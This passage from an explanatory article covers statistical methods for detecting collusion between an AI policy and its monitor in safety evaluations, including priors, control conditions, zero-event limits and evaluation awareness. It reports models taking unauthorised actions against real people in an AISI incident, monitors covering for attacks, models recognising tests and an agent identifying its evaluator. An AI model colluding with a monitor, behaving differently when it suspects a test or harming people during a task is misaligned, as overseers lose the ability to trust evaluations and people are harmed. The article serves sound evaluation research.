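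Observing 600 joint failures in 10,000 trials would practically rule out chance, but it would raise the probability of coordination only to 5%, because shared error would still be 19 times as probable as coordination. A more precise calculation that holds the margins fixed, as the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test does, raises the ratio against chance from 7 to well over 100 but leaves the probability of coordination just under 5%.

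The posterior depends heavily on the priors. If the evaluator had given shared error and coordination prior probabilities of 10% each, the posterior for coordination would be 32% instead of 3%. Evaluators should therefore publish the likelihoods so that readers can apply their own priors.

The priors have to come from information other than the count. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *RSS publishes report on dealing with uncertainty in medical "murder" cases*, suspicions of medical murder often start with a surprising series of events, such as an unusual number of deaths among one professional's patients. If investigators raise their prior because of those deaths and then use them as evidence, they count the deaths twice. An evaluator would make the same mistake by choosing a higher prior for a pair because it had 60 joint failures.

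The example also favors shared error and coordination, because both predict exactly the number of joint failures that occurred. Real explanations usually make less precise predictions. If shared error could produce any expected count from 46 to 100 with equal probability, 60 joint failures would be only about 2.5 times as likely under shared error as under chance.

### How a control condition changes the probabilities

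Shared error and coordination can produce the same number of joint failures, but a control condition that removes only the opportunity to coordinate can distinguish them. In 1,000 control trials, we would expect about 60 joint failures if shared error explains the excess over chance, and about 46, the chance level, if coordination explains it.

The table shows the posteriors for three possible pairs of results, starting from the same priors.

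| | Test 60, control 60 (1,000 trials each) | Test 60, control 46 (1,000 trials each) | Test 192, control 147 (3,200 trials each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance within classes** | 8% | 73% | 13% |
| **Shared error** | 91% | 20% | 5% |
| **Coordination** | 0.7% | 6% | 82% |

If both conditions have 60 joint failures, shared error becomes the likely explanation. If the test condition has 60 and the control has 46, coordination is twice as probable as it was without a control. But chance also becomes more probable, because 46 is exactly the count expected by chance and the 60 may be random variation. With 3,200 trials per condition, the number needed for 80% power in the earlier calculation, the same two rates make coordination the most probable explanation, even though its prior is 1%.

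The 82% depends on the three explanations being the only ones. An evaluator who thinks the control may also have made the tasks easier should add that as a fourth explanation with its own prior.

### The share of trials in which the models coordinate

Suppose an evaluator has good evidence that an excess comes from coordination. The next question is how often the models coordinate. Let f be the share of trials in which they do, c the joint failure rate in those trials, and q₀ the rate in all the others. The overall rate q is a weighted average:

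q = f × c + (1 − f) × q₀

Solving for f gives

f = (q − q₀) / (c − q₀)

If coordination always produces a joint failure, c is 1, and f in the example is (0.06 − 0.046)/(1 − 0.046), or about 1.5%, roughly 15 of the 1,000 trials.

This is the smallest share that could explain the excess, because less effective coordination would have to happen more often. Suppose the monitor covers for the policy but doesn't help the attack succeed. The joint failure rate then can't exceed the attack success rate, so c is at most 30% and f is at least 5.5%. If coordination raises the joint failure rate only to 10%, f is 26%. Evaluators can't tell from a single joint failure rate whether a pair coordinates rarely but effectively or often but badly. They could estimate c by telling the same models to work together, although models may coordinate better or worse when they aren't told to.

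The estimate of f is also no more precise than the estimate of the excess. If the 4.6% comes from 1,000 control trials, the 95% confidence interval for the excess runs from about −0.6 to 3.4 percentage points. If c is 1, f could then be anywhere from zero to about 3.5%.

At a share of 1.5%, a system that handled a million such attempts would have about 15,000 coordinated failures. These might also be the most damaging attempts, because a policy and monitor that choose when to coordinate have no reason to choose at random.

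An average over all trials can hide coordination that is concentrated in one class of task. Suppose the models coordinate only in a class that makes up 20 of the 1,000 trials. They would be coordinating in nearly three-quarters of those 20, with about 15 joint failures where chance would produce one. This would be obvious in the results for that class alone, but the joint failure rate across the whole evaluation would rise only from 4.6% to 6%. This is another reason to report each class separately, especially those where a failure would do the most harm.

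### When there are no joint failures

If an evaluation finds no joint failures, the true rate may still be above zero. Surgeons often face this problem when they report a series of operations without a death. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a formula called the *rule of three*. If an event doesn't occur in n cases, the upper 95% confidence limit for its rate is about 3/n, provided n is more than 30.

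The formula comes from finding the highest joint failure rate, p, at which n independent trials would still have a 5% chance of producing no joint failures. That chance is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting it equal to 5% gives a p of about 3/n. With no joint failures in 300 trials, the limit is 1%. Repeated runs of the same tasks raise this limit. With the earlier design effect of 4.8, 300 trials are equivalent to about 62 independent ones, and the limit is 4.8%.

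Whether a 1% limit is informative depends on the chance rate. The table shows the probability of zero joint failures in 300 independent trials.

| Chance rate | Expected joint failures | Probability of zero by chance | Probability of zero if the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 74% | 55% |
| 1% | 3 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 3% | 9 | About 1 in 9,000 | About 1 in 100 million |

At a chance rate of 0.1%, zero joint failures is the most likely outcome whether or not coordination doubles the rate, and observing it favors no doubling by a factor of only 1.35. Even a rate ten times the chance rate would fall just within the upper confidence limit. To lower that limit to 0.2%, the evaluators would need 1,500 trials without a joint failure, but chance alone would produce at least one joint failure in 78% of studies that size.

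At a chance rate of 3%, zero joint failures would be surprising. The monitor might be especially good at catching the attacks that work, which would make the two failures negatively dependent. Or the scoring might be faulty, for instance if a script matched the monitor's verdicts to the wrong trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a report of zero events to ask how thorough the detection methods were. An evaluator can check the scoring by running a few known joint failures through it and confirming that it counts them.

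The rule of three also does not use the evaluator's prior knowledge. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent for X-rays that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the risk of a serious reaction, about 12 times the old agent's known risk of 0.15%. But a doctor might expect the new agent's risk to be about the same as the old one's and be 95% sure that it is below 0.75%. Combining that prior with the 167 patients gives an upper limit of 0.11%. Winkler and colleagues found that even priors meant to represent no prior knowledge can give very different limits, because the data contain no events to outweigh them.

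Using an upper limit as the chance rate isn't always the cautious choice, even when the limit comes from a control condition. Suppose 300 control trials produce no joint failures, and the evaluator takes the upper limit of 1% as the chance rate. Three joint failures in 300 test trials would then be unsurprising. If the true chance rate is 0.1%, however, three or more would occur by chance in only about one study in 280. A high estimate of the chance rate makes a false finding of collusion less likely, but it also makes real coordination easier to miss. The evaluator should account for the uncertainty in the control count when comparing the two conditions, or run more control trials.

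### Problems that more trials cannot fix

A confidence limit applies only to trials like those in the evaluation. If the models behave differently elsewhere, a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of their behaviour in the evaluation, but not of their behaviour elsewhere.

The most direct threat is that models may recognise a test. In July 2026, models undergoing cybersecurity tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, took unauthorised actions against real people unconnected to the tests. AISI (2026) described its follow-up work in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. For the accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put several models through simulated cybersecurity challenges and read their reasoning for signs that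 they suspected a test.

Claude Mythos 5, the Anthropic model responsible for the most serious behaviour in the incident, considered that it might be in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the evaluation was for, it correctly identified an alignment test 45% of the time. Written reasoning may therefore understate how often a model could recognise a test.

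Newer Claude models took few or no unauthorised actions in these simulations, but they suspected an alignment test much more often. It is therefore unclear whether the newer models are better aligned or just better at recognising alignment tests. A low joint failure rate in a collusion evaluation would have the same two explanations.

A negative result can be much weaker if the pair suspects it is being tested. Suppose a pair never coordinates when it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 90% of trials. Then only 30 of 300 trials give information about its ordinary behaviour, and the upper limit on the joint failure rate rises from 1% to 10%. If the pair suspects a test in every trial, the trials set no upper limit. An evaluator usually can't tell which case applies.

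Suspicion can also make a positive result harder to interpret. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. A model that believes it is in a simulation may do things there that it wouldn't do elsewhere. Yet such statements are weak evidence that a model knows it is in a simulation, because models also make them during real work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for such statements in the company's internal use. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says its surroundings are simulated.

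More realistic tests help, but realism is hard to achieve. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent in one of its isolated test environments had identified the institute by name, despite countermeasures, and worked out a timeline of some of its research.

Evaluation tasks may also differ from the work the models do in practice. If only the mix of tasks differs, the evaluator can correct for it by reweighting. In the two-class example, chance produces joint failures in 9% of trials in one class and 0.2% in the other, or 4.6% overall because the evaluation has equal numbers of both. If the first class made up only 10% of real work, the chance rate there would be about 1.1%. The excess over chance needs the same reweighting. But reweighting can't supply results for kinds of task that the evaluation left out. Järviniemi and colleagues, for example, studied only cybersecurity challenges and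 give no evidence on how far their findings apply to other situations.

Finally, the models may coordinate only under conditions that the evaluation never creates. Two models that work together for weeks might learn to predict each other better than two that meet for the first time in an hour-long trial. 300,000 hour-long trials without a joint failure put the rate for such trials below 0.001%, but they don't limit the rate after weeks of shared work.
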